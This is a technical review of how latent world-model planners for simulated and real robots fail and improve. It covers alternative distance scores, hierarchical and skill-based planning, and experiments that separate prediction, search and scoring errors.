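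The new score also changed which plans the search found. The best of 300 candidates would have brought the dot 38 pixels closer to the goal when latent distance guided the search, and 128 pixels closer when the step estimate did. So a lack of good candidates is weak evidence that the search is the problem.

The step estimate needs recordings that cover the route. Success was 37 percent when the training pairs were at most 50 steps apart and 98 percent when they came from the full length of the recordings. When few of the recordings passed through the doorway, success was zero. As with learned proposals, part of the difficulty becomes collecting suitable data. If the estimate were perfect, the planner would need to look only one step ahead, because the score would already account for the rest of the route.

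Both studies' step estimates are designed or trained to treat both directions of travel alike. That suits a dot moving between rooms, but not a task in which a robot can easily knock a part off the table and cannot put it back.

The method helped less outside navigation. Success rose from 15.0 to 87.5 percent in a maze with several walls, but only from 88.7 to 94.0 percent for the robot arm and from 6.7 to 11.0 percent for the cube. For the T-shaped block, Li and colleagues combined latent distance with a learned score for the state of the task. This made no significant difference at offset 25, but success rose from 40.0 to 52.7 percent at offset 50 and from 16.0 to 22.0 percent at offset 75. The selected plans ended much closer to the goal than before, but usually not close enough to succeed.

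Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, change the training of the world model as well as the score. Their method, RC-aux, trains LeWorldModel to predict several steps ahead and adds a small network that estimates the chance of getting from one state to another within h steps. The labels come from recordings. For example, a state that appears 12 steps later counts as reachable within 15 steps but not within 10. The planner then uses the cost

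C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² · max(m, 1 − λR),

where R is the highest estimated chance, at any point along the plan, of reaching the goal in the steps that remain. The weight λ determines how much the estimate counts, and m is a small minimum. With λ = 0.85, a plan that seems certain to arrive in time has its cost cut to 15 percent.

The baseline is a LeWorldModel that received the same amount of extra training. Wall is another navigation task with an obstacle.

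| Task | LeWorldModel with extra training | RC-aux |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52.8% | 83.6% |
| Two rooms | 88.8% | 98.0% |
| Reaching with an arm | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Moving a cube | 72.8% | 76.0% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 91.2% | 90.8% |

The gains for the arm and the cube are smaller than the typical variation between groups of test episodes. On Wall, much of the gain came from better predictions. With the planner still using plain latent distance, multi-step training raised success from 52.8 to 69.6 percent, while reachability training alone raised it to 60.0 percent. In the two-room task, reachability training mattered more, raising success from 84.8 to 92.4 percent, while multi-step training raised it to 86.4 percent.

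RC-aux's planning rule also helps little when the goal lies beyond the planning horizon. R should then be close to zero for every plan, so the planner can rely only on latent distance.

### Measuring distance along the latent manifold

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the latents of real images lie near a manifold, a curved surface of few dimensions. If so, two latents can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like the two ends of a rolled-up map. On this view, a planner should measure distance along the surface.

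Their October 2026 method encodes 5,000 training images and links two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Each link is as long as the latent distance between its ends, since latent distance is fairly reliable over short ranges. The score of a plan is then the length of the shortest path through these links,

min over i, j of ‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − g‖,

where q is the predicted final latent and g is the goal's. The images v_i and v_j are among the four nearest to q and g, and D_ij is the length of the shortest linked path between them. If q and g are already close neighbours, the score is simply the distance between them. The method requires no further training and no information about positions, actions or the order of the images.

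The table gives success rates with latent distance as the planner's score, then with path length. The far goals are at offset 75 for the two rooms and 100 for the other tasks. The last column shows results with the real simulator in place of the predictor, on a third of the same goals.

| Task | Near goals (offset 25) | Far goals | Far goals, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 91.4% → 99.8% | 27.3% → 94.6% | 19% → 100% |
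| Reaching with an arm | 99.6% → 99.4% | 80.6% → 100% | – |
| Moving a cube | 47.6% → 57.9% | 34.8% → 50.6% | 38% → 74% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 90.6% → 91.2% | 12.8% → 27.9% | 13% → 36% |

The two-room result with exact predictions is hard to explain unless latent distance misled the search, because the same search reached every goal once it had a better score. A larger search did not make up for the bad score, since using four times as many candidates with latent distance raised success at the longest offsets by at most 3.2 points on any task.

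You and colleagues also mapped the score across the two rooms. Latent distance was low around the goal, but it also dipped in regions far away. In one failed attempt, the dot stopped 83 pixels from the goal by the shortest route, at a position that scored in the best 3 percent. Retrieved recordings may have helped Gao and colleagues' planner by starting the search beyond such traps.

The traps may also explain why exact predictions slightly lowered success in this task when the planner scored plans by latent distance, as they had in Gao and colleagues' test. With exact predictions, the dot sometimes stopped beside the doorway because moving on would have raised the latent distance at first. Prediction errors may occasionally have hidden that rise and let the dot continue.

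Path length also penalises predictions far from any training image, which might explain the improvement if it keeps the search from exploiting the model's errors. To test this, You and colleagues kept the penalty but replaced the paths with direct distances between the images. Success for the far two-room goals was then 41.3 percent, compared with 94.6 percent for paths. The main gains also held on two further training runs and on the checkpoint from Maes and colleagues.

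For the cube, prediction and scoring errors compounded each other. On the goals that You and colleagues tested with the simulator, the original planner succeeded 31 percent of the time. Exact predictions alone added 7 percentage points and scoring by path length added 19, but the two together added 43, so it makes little sense to assign each of these failures to either the model or the score.

For the T-shaped block, 64 percent of attempts on far goals failed even with exact predictions and the better score. You et al. suspect that contact is the difficulty. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube cannot lift it, yet its latent may be almost the same as that of a gripper holding the cube. Links between neighbouring latents would miss this difference, and they can also create false shortcuts. With half as many images, one link in the two-room task passed through the wall, and success for far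 goals fell from 96 to 73 percent on the set the researchers checked, although having fewer images may also have hurt in other ways.

Sometimes latent distance is a good score, but the model's predictions make it unreliable. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with goals inside the planning horizon. Latent distance separated successful plans from failures well when they computed it from real outcomes, but no better than chance when they used predicted ones. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) report that the scores of two other latent models are better than chance but often lead the planner to reject a successful plan that the search has already found.

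### Scoring a step that the planner never executes

A planner may score a plan by where it ends, even if it replans before getting there. Suppose the goal is 5 steps away, and the planner plans 25 steps ahead but executes only the first 5 before replanning. A plan that wanders for 20 steps and then goes to the goal scores as well as one that goes straight there and stays. The planner may execute 5 steps of wandering, replan, and do the same again.

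Vesessook and Yang studied this mismatch in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026). They repaired planning with LeWorldModel-style models in the two-room and T-shaped block tasks by scoring each plan at the last step the planner would execute. Adding up the cost over all of a plan's steps, which rewards early arrival, helped substantially across a broader set of standard tasks. The mismatch cannot explain the failures that Singh and You and colleagues found, because their planners executed each plan to its end.

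The planner can also score actions that the robot never takes. In a two-room stress test from *FlexiWorld* (2026), about a fifth of the selected action values exceeded the environment's limits. The environment reduced them to the limit, but the planner had scored the original values. Scoring the reduced values instead raised success from 78 to 94 percent in one setting and from 69 to 91 percent in a harder one.

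Correcting the time step was not enough on Far Door, a deceptive version of the two-room task. Vesessook and Yang tried single-number scores there, including some with a learned value function, and the planner reached 26.5 percent of the goals with the best one. Step estimates and path lengths do far better in the ordinary two-room task, so either Far Door is much harder or one of those scores would have helped there too. Giving the planner intermediate waypoints and a separate controller for moving between them raised success to between 78.8 and 92.7 percent.

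## The view that plans should be made in larger steps

Waypoints help because they replace one long plan with several short ones. Some researchers conclude that the whole problem comes from the number of steps. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, world models make long-range planning tractable "not by rolling farther, but by changing the unit of planning." A planner designed this way chooses among macro-actions, each standing for a sequence of primitive actions, such as all the movements that take a robot to a door.

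### Fewer and larger choices

The case for larger steps is strong because, as the number of steps increases, prediction errors and the number of possible plans tend to grow and the score tends to weaken. A planner that needs only a few steps could avoid all three problems.

Suppose a task takes 100 primitive actions, with five options for each. There are 5^100 possible plans, or about 8 × 10^69, and simulating one takes 100 predictions. If the planner instead picks ten macro-actions, each ten steps long and chosen from five options, there are only about 9.8 million plans, and simulating one takes ten predictions.

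Planning in larger steps makes the choice of actions coarser. Ten primitive actions can be combined in 9.8 million ways, and the menu contains only five of these sequences. If the task requires one of the others, search cannot find a working plan. A menu with all 9.8 million would make every plan available, but the planner would again have 5^100 plans to search. Larger steps therefore help only if the menu leaves out most sequences and keeps the useful ones.

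Prediction involves a similar trade-off. If a model's error is 0.01 per primitive step, the simulation lemma bounds its error over 100 steps at 1.0, which is useless. For a coarse model with an error of 0.03 per macro-action, the bound over ten macro-actions is 0.3. The coarse model loses this advantage if its error reaches 0.10 per macro-action.

The planner can also use a coarse plan only to choose subgoals, which are intermediate states to aim for, and then search for the primitive actions that lead to the next one. If the coarse plan gave the right state after every ten steps, the planner could search each stretch separately. Ten searches through all 9.8 million ten-step sequences would cover about 98 million sequences.

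### A coarse model and a fine model

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, a planner of this kind. It has two world models that share one encoder. The fine model predicts short steps from primitive actions, and the coarse model predicts longer steps from macro-actions. Each macro-action is a list of four numbers in the robot experiments and eight in the mazes.

To train the coarse model, the researchers pick several moments from a recording. An action encoder compresses the actions between two neighbouring moments into a macro-action, and the coarse model learns to predict the latent at the later moment. Planning then works from the top down:

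1. The planner searches for the macro-actions l₁, …, l_H that minimise ‖z_g − F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z)‖₁. Here z is the current latent, z_g is the goal's latent, and F₂ gives the coarse model's final prediction. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences.
2. It takes the coarse model's prediction after the first macro-action, z̃₁, as the subgoal.
3. It searches for the primitive actions a₁, …, a_h that minimise ‖z̃₁ − F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z)‖₁, where F₁ is the fine model.
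4. The robot executes the first few of these actions and observes the result, and the planner repeats both searches.

The table compares HWM with a flat planner, which has no upper level and searches directly for primitive actions.

| Task | Flat | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block, offset 25 | 84% | 89% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, offset 50 | 55% | 78% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, offset 75 | 17% | 61% |
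| New mazes, goal 5–8 cells away | 100% | 100% |
| New mazes, goal 9–12 cells away | 84% | 95% |
| New mazes, goal 13–16 cells away | 44% | 83% |
| Real robot, picking up and placing a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Real robot, picking up and placing a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot, opening or closing a drawer | 29% | 71% |

The gains for the block and the mazes grow with distance, as they should if the argument is right. For the block at offset 75, the flat planner looked 15 predictions ahead, while HWM's coarse plans started with five. Model size does not explain the difference, since a flat model with slightly more parameters than the hierarchical one reached only 15 percent. The gain in the hardest mazes is less certain. In a separate comparison of model sizes, a flat model about the same size as the one in the table reached 63 percent instead of 44, which would cut the gain from 39 points to 20.

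The researchers also measured prediction error on robot recordings. Predicting two seconds ahead takes up to 16 predictions with the fine model and one with the coarse model. The fine model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the coarse model beyond about 1.5 seconds. These results support the argument about compounding error and the decision to keep a fine model for short distances.

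But making fewer predictions was not enough to improve success. When each macro-action in the mazes listed its primitive actions in full instead of compressing them, success fell from 95 to 52 percent at medium distances and from 83 to 37 percent in the hardest mazes, both worse than the flat planner. Success also depended on the size of the steps. In the hardest mazes, it was 50 percent when each coarse step covered 6 time steps, 78 percent with 12, and 75 percent with 14.

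### Tasks that require moving away from the goal

The flat planner failed in all 100 attempts to pick up and place an object, although these tasks are fairly short. The robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it, as the dot does when a wall stands in its way.

In an invented example on a straight line, the gripper starts at 0, the cup is 10 cm to its left, and both should end up 20 cm to the right of 0. The score adds the squared distances of the gripper and the cup from their goals, so it starts at 20² + 30² = 1,300, and lower is better. Reaching for the cup raises the score to 1,800, while moving the empty gripper to the target lowers it to 900. Fetching the cup scores better only if the planner looks ahead at least 19 cm of movement. With a shorter horizon, the robot moves its empty gripper to the target and stays there.

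A coarse planner that looks 40 cm ahead covers the whole task, so the right plan has a score of zero. Its first subgoal might be to have the gripper at the cup. The fine planner can reach this subgoal by always moving closer to it, so neither planner has to choose a plan that ends with a worse score.

To check whether the fine model was good enough, the researchers gave the flat planner a photograph of the grasp as a subgoal. Its success rose from 0 to 80 percent for both objects, which was also HWM's rate with the same photographs. The model could therefore predict the necessary movements, and the flat planner had failed because it aimed directly at the final image. This is better evidence for a misleading score than for too many steps. (The 70 percent for the cup also rests on less evidence than its 50 trials suggest, because they were five repeats of ten set-ups and the repeats almost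 always had the same outcome.)

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a planner that looks five steps ahead. The planner succeeded in 30 percent of episodes when it aimed at the final goal, and in 76 percent when it aimed at states five steps ahead, taken from an expert's run of the same episode. Looking thirty steps ahead towards the final goal raised success only to 47 percent. A nearby target can help more than a longer rollout, but the planner still needs a way to find such targets without an expert.

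### Separate representations for the two levels

HWM measures progress in the same latent space at both levels. If distant states look about equally far from the goal in that space, longer steps do not fix the problem. Good control may also depend on details that are irrelevant to the route, such as the position of a walking robot's legs.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the upper levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the information about its legs, which is hard to predict far ahead. Success rose from 18 percent with a flat planner to 73 percent with three levels. Neither better scoring of plans nor planning at several levels was enough alone. A flat planner that scored its plans in the top level's latent space reached only 22 percent, and three levels that shared one latent space succeeded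 little more than half as often as three levels with separate spaces.

The researchers also found that subgoals give the fine planner a steadier measure of progress. Along expert trajectories, the distance to the final goal often stalled or rose. Across tasks, the rank correlation between elapsed time and the decrease in distance was 0.48 to 0.75 for the final goal and 0.89 to 1.00 for the next subgoal.

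*Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents the Dual-Latent World Model, which has two levels. A second encoder turns a short series of fine latents into one coarse latent, and training the coarse level does not change the fine one. The planner first finds a coarse route of subgoals. It then searches for primitive actions, encoding the fine model's predictions as coarse latents to compare them with each subgoal. Near the end, it switches to fine latents and aims directly at the goal, because two states can match in the coarse space and still differ in a detail that affects whether the plan succeeds.

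At offset 100, the model averaged 69.5 percent success over five tasks, compared with 38.6 percent for LeWorldModel. Most of this improvement came from changes to the fine level, such as training it on its own predictions. Using the same fine model without the coarse one lowered success by about 12 points on average, so the fine-level changes account for the other 18 or so. The coarse level added 24 points in the two-room task and 21.5 points with the T-shaped block, but only 4 to 6.5 points in the other three tasks.

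The separate encoder raised the planner's success rate in the two-room task. At offset 100, the planner succeeded 93 percent of the time with the learned coarse latents and 41 percent of the time with the same series of fine latents without re-encoding.

### Skills that correct their own errors

A macro-action can also be a skill, which observes what happens and adjusts its movements in response. These adjustments can make a long plan much more likely to succeed. If each of 100 primitive actions works with probability 0.95, a fixed plan succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. If a skill can detect each failure and retry that action once, the probability per action rises to 0.9975, and the plan succeeds 78 percent of the time.

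Gürtler and Martius (2025), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Predictable Skills*, train skills for this purpose in a system called SPlaTES (Stable Planning with Temporally Extended Skills). Each skill runs for K steps. A coarse model learns to predict where each skill ends up, and the skills learn to end up where the model predicts. A skill a that starts in state s and ends in state s′ is rated by

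φ = log [ p(s′ | s, a) / average of p(s′ | s, aᵢ) over random skills aᵢ ],

where p is the model's predicted probability. The value is high if the model expected this result from this skill but not from most others, so the skills become both predictable and different from one another. During training, a skill gets a reward at every step for any increase in φ.

A skill also receives its starting state and the number of steps since it began, which lets it detect when it has drifted off course. When the researchers briefly pushed a simulated four-legged robot sideways, the skill brought it back to the predicted path. Skills from an older method, which lack this information, stayed off course. Removing this information from SPlaTES reduced its success in a maze by about 45 percent.

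Because the coarse model needs only one prediction per skill, SPlaTES can plan for a whole episode of up to 1,400 steps. It learned to lift a block over a barrier, while TD-MPC2, a strong flat method, kept pressing the block against the barrier's base. In the mazes, only SPlaTES reached goals that required a long detour around a wall.

Better exploration does not fully explain this success, although skills do carry a robot farther than random movements. Gürtler and Martius tested this by training a flat agent, which combines short rollouts with a value function, on SPlaTES's own experience. The agent learned the barrier task almost perfectly but did much worse in the mazes, and in the largest one it again headed greedily for the goal.

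The method needs a reward that reflects progress throughout the task, because it uses that reward to learn which features of a state matter. The coarse model also gets only one training example for every K steps. H-JEPA had a related problem with the T-shaped block. The recorded episodes were short, so a three-level model could use only 58 percent as many transitions as a flat one, and it performed poorly.

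### Subgoals that look good only to the model

A coarse plan is useless if the fine planner cannot reach its first subgoal. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Mind the Gap* when they added a coarse level to an existing LeWorldModel. For the T-shaped block, success at offset 50 fell from 52.7 to 38.7 percent. The fine planner succeeded 73.3 percent of the time when its subgoals were real future states from the recordings, so it was not the main cause of the drop.

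The coarse search had exploited its model. On a plan with two macro-actions, the model's squared error with the recorded macro-actions was 0.081 for the first prediction and 0.216 for the second. With macro-actions chosen by CEM, the first prediction was 0.347 away from the recorded state and the second only 0.011. CEM had found macro-actions that seemed to end at the goal but passed through a poor intermediate state. Some of the 0.347 could reflect a valid alternative route, but the drop in success suggests that most of these subgoals were bad.

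*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in H-JEPA planners. For the T-shaped block, gradient-based search found plans with a predicted cost of 16.9 and succeeded 42 percent of the time. A network trained to propose plans resembling the recordings had a much higher predicted cost, 73.7, but succeeded slightly more often, 48 percent of the time.

One response is to keep the coarse search close to recorded behaviour. When Caselli and colleagues sampled macro-actions near those in the training data, success rose to 48.7 percent at offset 50 and 32.7 percent at offset 75, where the flat planner reached 18.0 percent. Following one fixed list of subgoals instead of repeating the coarse search raised success to 64.0 percent at offset 50 but lowered it to 22.0 percent at offset 75. These figures are for the best settings in each case, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

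Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, replace HWM's coarse search. They train a small network on recordings to steer the coarse model towards a suitable subgoal, and leave both world models unchanged. Success rose from 35.3 to 71.1 percent in the maze with the four-legged robot, from 51.3 to 70.4 percent for moving a cube, and from 72 to 100 percent in a task with four rooms. It stayed at 48.7 percent for the T-shaped block. Subgoals spaced evenly between the start and goal latents gave at most 4.7 percent success on any task, so placing subgoals close together does not help unless the robot can reach them.

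### Long plans made of large steps

Larger steps slow the decline in success with distance, but success still falls in nearly all of these systems. HWM's success rate fell from 89 to 61 percent for the T-shaped block between offsets 25 and 75, and the Dual-Latent World Model's fell from 98 to 41 percent between offsets 25 and 100. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compares primitive actions with learned skills using the same data and planner. As the goal moved from 20 to 80 steps away, success fell from 87 to 42 percent with primitive actions and from 92 to 62 percent with skills.

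*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, October 2026) investigates the remaining failures. A simulated arm rearranges six blocks, and the researchers computed the minimum number of skills each task needs, which ranged from 1 to 14. One skill, such as stacking one block on another, takes 256 control steps, but the world model predicts its result in a single step.

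A planner that chose arm positions instead of skills solved 1 percent of the one-skill tasks and none of the longer ones. A planner that chose labelled skills solved 93 to 96 percent of the tasks with up to six skills. Its success declined on longer tasks and was near zero beyond 12 skills. Some of its advantage came from hand-written rules about which skills are possible in a given state. Without those rules, its success at short horizons was 10 to 47 points lower.

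The researchers attribute the decline to the search. Their planner uses beam search, which extends partial plans one skill at a time and keeps only the 32 whose predicted states come closest to the goal. To rebuild a tower in a different order, the robot may first have to put blocks aside. These moves can leave the distance to the goal unchanged or increase it, so the search may discard the plan before later moves reduce that distance.

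In one 14-skill task, the model gave optimal plans a cost of 7 to 20 and random plans a cost of about 300, so the model itself could distinguish good plans from random ones. Keeping 256 partial plans instead of 32 did not improve success, which suggests that the distance score was rejecting the beginnings of good plans, not just that the search was too small. In another 14-skill task, where putting blocks aside happened to lower the predicted distance early on, the same planner succeeded in 87 percent of trials.

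Skills therefore let this planner, which had failed at almost any single block move, reliably plan six. Beyond six moves, it had the same difficulty as the flat planner that could not pick up a cup, but with whole skills instead of small movements.

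## Experiments that separate prediction, search and scoring

A failed attempt looks the same whether the model predicted wrongly, the search never tried a working plan, or the score preferred a bad one. To tell these causes apart, researchers can replace one part of the planner with something better and leave the rest alone. If a single cause accounted for all the failures, the success rate should respond as follows:

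| Cause of the failures | Exact dynamics, same score | Stronger search | Choice by true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| Search | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Misleading score | Little change | Little change | Rises |

For the last column, the researcher runs the search as usual, executes its final candidates in a simulator, and picks the one that ends closest to the goal. This cannot help if none of the candidates works. Using true outcomes to guide the search from its first round is a different test, because it also changes which candidates the search produces.

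Three studies from late 2026 made such replacements in planners that other groups had released. All three examined DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, latent world models that use the same existing image encoder but different predictors.

### Executing every candidate

Zhang and Li used four tasks, with 144 episodes each. In PointMaze, the planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. In Wall, a dot has to reach the next room through a door. The third task is pushing a T-shaped block. The fourth, tested only with JEPA-WM, is moving a robot arm's gripper past a wall. Every plan covers 30 time steps. At the first decision of each episode, Zhang and Li executed all 64 candidate plans from the last round of a small CEM search, each from the same starting state.

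They gave each candidate a true cost J, which is its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that still counts as success. A candidate with J below 1 succeeds. To measure how well the score chooses, they calculated the normalised regret,

NR = Σ (J_chosen − J_best) / Σ (J_average − J_best),

where the sums run over episodes. It is 0 if the score always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than a random pick. Suppose the candidates have an average cost of 3.0, the best costs 0.5, and the score picks one that costs 1.5. The regret is then 0.4, and the chosen plan fails although a working one was available.

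To remove the prediction errors but keep the score, they then measured latent distance from the image of the state that each candidate actually reached. The table shows the normalised regret for JEPA-WM. DINO-WM gave similar results on the three tasks where they tested it.

| Task | First round, predicted outcomes | Last round, predicted outcomes | Last round, real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
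| Wall | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Moving the gripper past a wall | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

In PointMaze, prediction errors caused nearly all of the regret. With the block, they caused very little of it, so latent distance would be a poor guide to the final candidates even with a perfect predictor. The score generally did worse in the last round than in the first, probably because CEM had already used it to discard the candidates that were easy to distinguish by score.

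Counting successes shows how much the poor choices cost. The small search ran 5 rounds of 64 candidates, and the released planners' own setting is 30 rounds of 300. These are the percentages for JEPA-WM:

| Task and search | Some final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
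| Wall, small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| Wall, large | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 |
| T-shaped block, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| T-shaped block, large | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

With the small search, PointMaze plans mostly failed because a working candidate was available but wasn't chosen. On the other two tasks, there was usually no working candidate to choose. After the large search, the top-scored candidate did about as well as a random one. In the block task, the final candidates in an episode usually all succeeded or all failed, so the choice among them rarely mattered. In PointMaze and Wall, more than half of the episodes had both working and failing candidates, but even in those episodes the top-scored candidate did little or no better than a random one. A good success rate is therefore weak evidence that the score chooses well among the final candidates.

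Zhang and Li also tried to improve the score in PointMaze by training a network to estimate the number of steps between two states. The new score halved the regret on a fixed set of candidates, but it made the planner less successful. The original planner succeeded in 33 of 48 episodes, compared with 28 when the new score was used only to choose among the final candidates and 21 when it was used throughout the search. In most of the episodes lost this way, the plan chosen with the new score ended closer to the goal in position and velocity combined, but not in position alone, which is the only criterion for success. Latent distance already worked well on real outcomes in this task, which left little room for improvement.

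### Scoring a known solution

When a search fails to find a working plan, the planner's score might still have ranked that plan best if the search had tried it. Jia and colleagues tested this on tasks with a known solution, usually a recorded sequence of actions whose final image served as the goal. After each failure, they computed the planner's cost for the known solution. If that cost was lower than the cost of every candidate they compared it with, they classified the failure as a search failure, and otherwise as a scoring failure.

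The goals were close enough for a single plan to reach. The table shows how many failures were search failures.

| Task | DINO-WM | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 29 of 34 | 23 of 28 (JEPA-WM) |
| Wall | 19 of 25 | – |
| Metaworld arm tasks | 0 of 67 | 0 of 85 (JEPA-WM) |
| RoboCasa kitchen tasks | 0 of 15 | 0 of 10 (V-JEPA-2-AC) |

The kitchen results are less informative than the others, since a robot that stood still would have solved 69 of the 90 tasks.

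Jia and colleagues' "scoring failures" include prediction errors, because the planner computes its cost from predicted outcomes. On Metaworld, prediction errors seem to be most of the problem. When one plan for a task succeeded and another failed, the successful plan had the smaller latent distance in 98 percent of cases when the distance was computed from real outcomes, but in only 25 percent when it was computed from predictions. The known solution had a median predicted cost of 0.58 and a real cost of zero. CEM's lowest-cost candidate had a predicted cost of 0.32 but a real cost of 0.63, so the search had found plans whose cost the model underestimated.

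This seems to contradict Zhang and Li's arm result, where using real outcomes hardly improved the ranking. The likely reason is that the goal was too far away. None of the planner's candidates could reach it within 30 steps, so the score was used to rank plans that all fell short. Jia and colleagues saw the same difficulty when they moved the Metaworld goals 100 steps away. In all 44 failures, the first 30 actions of an expert's solution scored no better than the planner's candidates. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* also reports failures with a perfect predictor when the goal lies beyond the rollout.

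The cause of failure can also change while the task stays the same. Jia and colleagues stored the predictor's numbers at lower precision, which makes its predictions worse, and changed nothing else. On 32 block-pushing tasks, the share of DINO-WM's failures caused by scoring rose from 22 percent at full precision to 80 percent at 6 bits. For JEPA-WM, scoring failures became the majority only at 4 bits. Doubling the distance to the goal also increased DINO-WM's scoring failures, from 3 of 20 failures to 13 of 25, but 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 failures were still search failures.

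If this diagnosis is right, recorded actions should help in different ways on different tasks. For the T-shaped block, starting CEM from similar recordings solved about 80 of 96 episodes, while averaging the 30 most similar recordings and executing the result solved 44. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging solved 127, while using the model to choose among the same 30 recordings solved 84 or 87, depending on the model. Part of averaging's advantage came from looking up recordings by the hand's goal position, since it solved 13 tasks without that information.

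### Strengthening the search

A larger search should help if the search is missing good plans, but do little if the model scores bad plans too favorably. Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates per round. For the block, success rose from 62 to 70 of 96 episodes with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with each model, but success went from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM. The increase from 27 to 34 could be due to chance. Across the Metaworld tasks, improvements in predicted cost were almost uncorrelated with improvements in real cost.

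Enlarging the search had a much bigger effect in Zhang and Li's experiments because their small search was so limited. When the planner executed a single plan without replanning, the larger search raised success from 12.5 to 67.4 percent with the block and from 27.1 to 73.6 percent in Wall.

They also tested whether a planner should spend its rollouts on one large search or on several smaller ones with new observations in between. In the block task, one search with 1,920 candidates succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, while replanning six times with up to 1,920 candidates in total succeeded in 52. The new observations therefore brought no net benefit there. Replanning clearly helped in PointMaze, where it succeeded 89.6 percent of the time with at most 1,920 candidates, compared with 77.1 percent for a single plan chosen from 9,000.

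Yin and colleagues improved the search without making it larger. The models they studied receive actions in groups of five, but CEM draws each action independently. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, because movements in different directions cancel. In the recorded block-pushing data, the averages of five actions had a standard deviation of 0.89. CEM therefore rarely sampled movements as large as those people had used to push the block.

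One experiment compared ordinary CEM with a "rate-matched" version on DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and DDP-WM. The rate-matched version draws one action per block and repeats it five times. For each model, both versions used the same score and number of rollouts.

| Tasks | Episodes | Failures, ordinary CEM | Failures, rate-matched CEM | Failures due to search, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 396 | 65 | 43 | 34% |
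| Wall and PointMaze | 792 | 70 | 18 | 74% |
| All | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

The last column follows from how Yin and colleagues define the two kinds of error. The model error is the lowest failure rate any planner could achieve with the same model, score and budget. A planner's search error is the rest of its failure rate. Nobody can test every planner, but the model error can't be higher than the failure rate of the best one tried. Rate-matched CEM failed in 5.1 percent of episodes and ordinary CEM in 11.4 percent, so search error accounts for at least 55 percent of ordinary CEM's failures. Allowing for chance lowers this minimum to 38 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

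Larger movements were evidently necessary for rate-matched CEM to outperform ordinary CEM. In a further test with DDP-WM, rate-matched CEM failed 18 times when it drew actions with its normal standard deviation of 1, but 44 times when the standard deviation was 0.45. Ordinary CEM failed 36 times. This counts against the explanation that repeating an action five times, which makes it a simple macro-action, helped by giving the planner fewer choices to make.

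Under these definitions, even exploiting the model's mistakes counts as search error if another planner avoids doing so. For example, one JEPA-WM planner executes the single best-scored candidate, whereas CEM executes the average of its elites. With repeated actions, that planner's success with the block fell from 52 to 34 of 96 episodes. In the 24 episodes that Yin and colleagues examined, its plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132 and a real cost of 0.535, and 35 percent of their five-step movements were outside the range of the training data. The definition of search error also excludes planners that use a second learned model, so Gao and colleagues' gains from retrieved recordings are not strictly evidence of it.

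### When a bad score looks like poor coverage

Gao and colleagues blamed the search because, even with exact dynamics, nearly all failed episodes had no candidate plan that worked. Singh blamed the score because replacing it raised success on distant two-room goals from 26 to 98 percent with the same model and search. Both conclusions can hold in CEM, because each round samples near the plans that scored best in the previous round, so the score affects whether the search finds a plan that works.

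Suppose that 1 percent of random plans move a dot through a door. A first batch of 300 then has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one working plan. But if 30 plans that press against the wall score better, no working plan becomes an elite, and the next batch clusters around the wall. By the last round, no working candidates are left. A researcher who checks only that round would conclude that the search never found a working plan, when it had found one and discarded it because of its low score.

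A good score helps the search find working plans. In Zhang and Li's small search with JEPA-WM, which used 64 candidates in every round, the proportion of episodes with a working candidate rose between the first and last rounds from 4.2 to 26.4 percent for the block and from 1.4 to 36.1 percent in Wall. CEM carries only what it learns from the scores into the next round, so most of the last round's coverage came from the score.

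Testing a known solution does not completely solve the problem either, because the score can rank a finished route through the door above everything else and still rank a plan that gets halfway there below one that presses against the wall. Jia and colleagues would call this a search failure. They checked the score near known solutions for the block by randomly changing the actions. When one changed plan succeeded and another failed, the successful one had the lower cost 95 percent of the time. This suggests the score is reliable near a solution, but CEM usually starts far from one.

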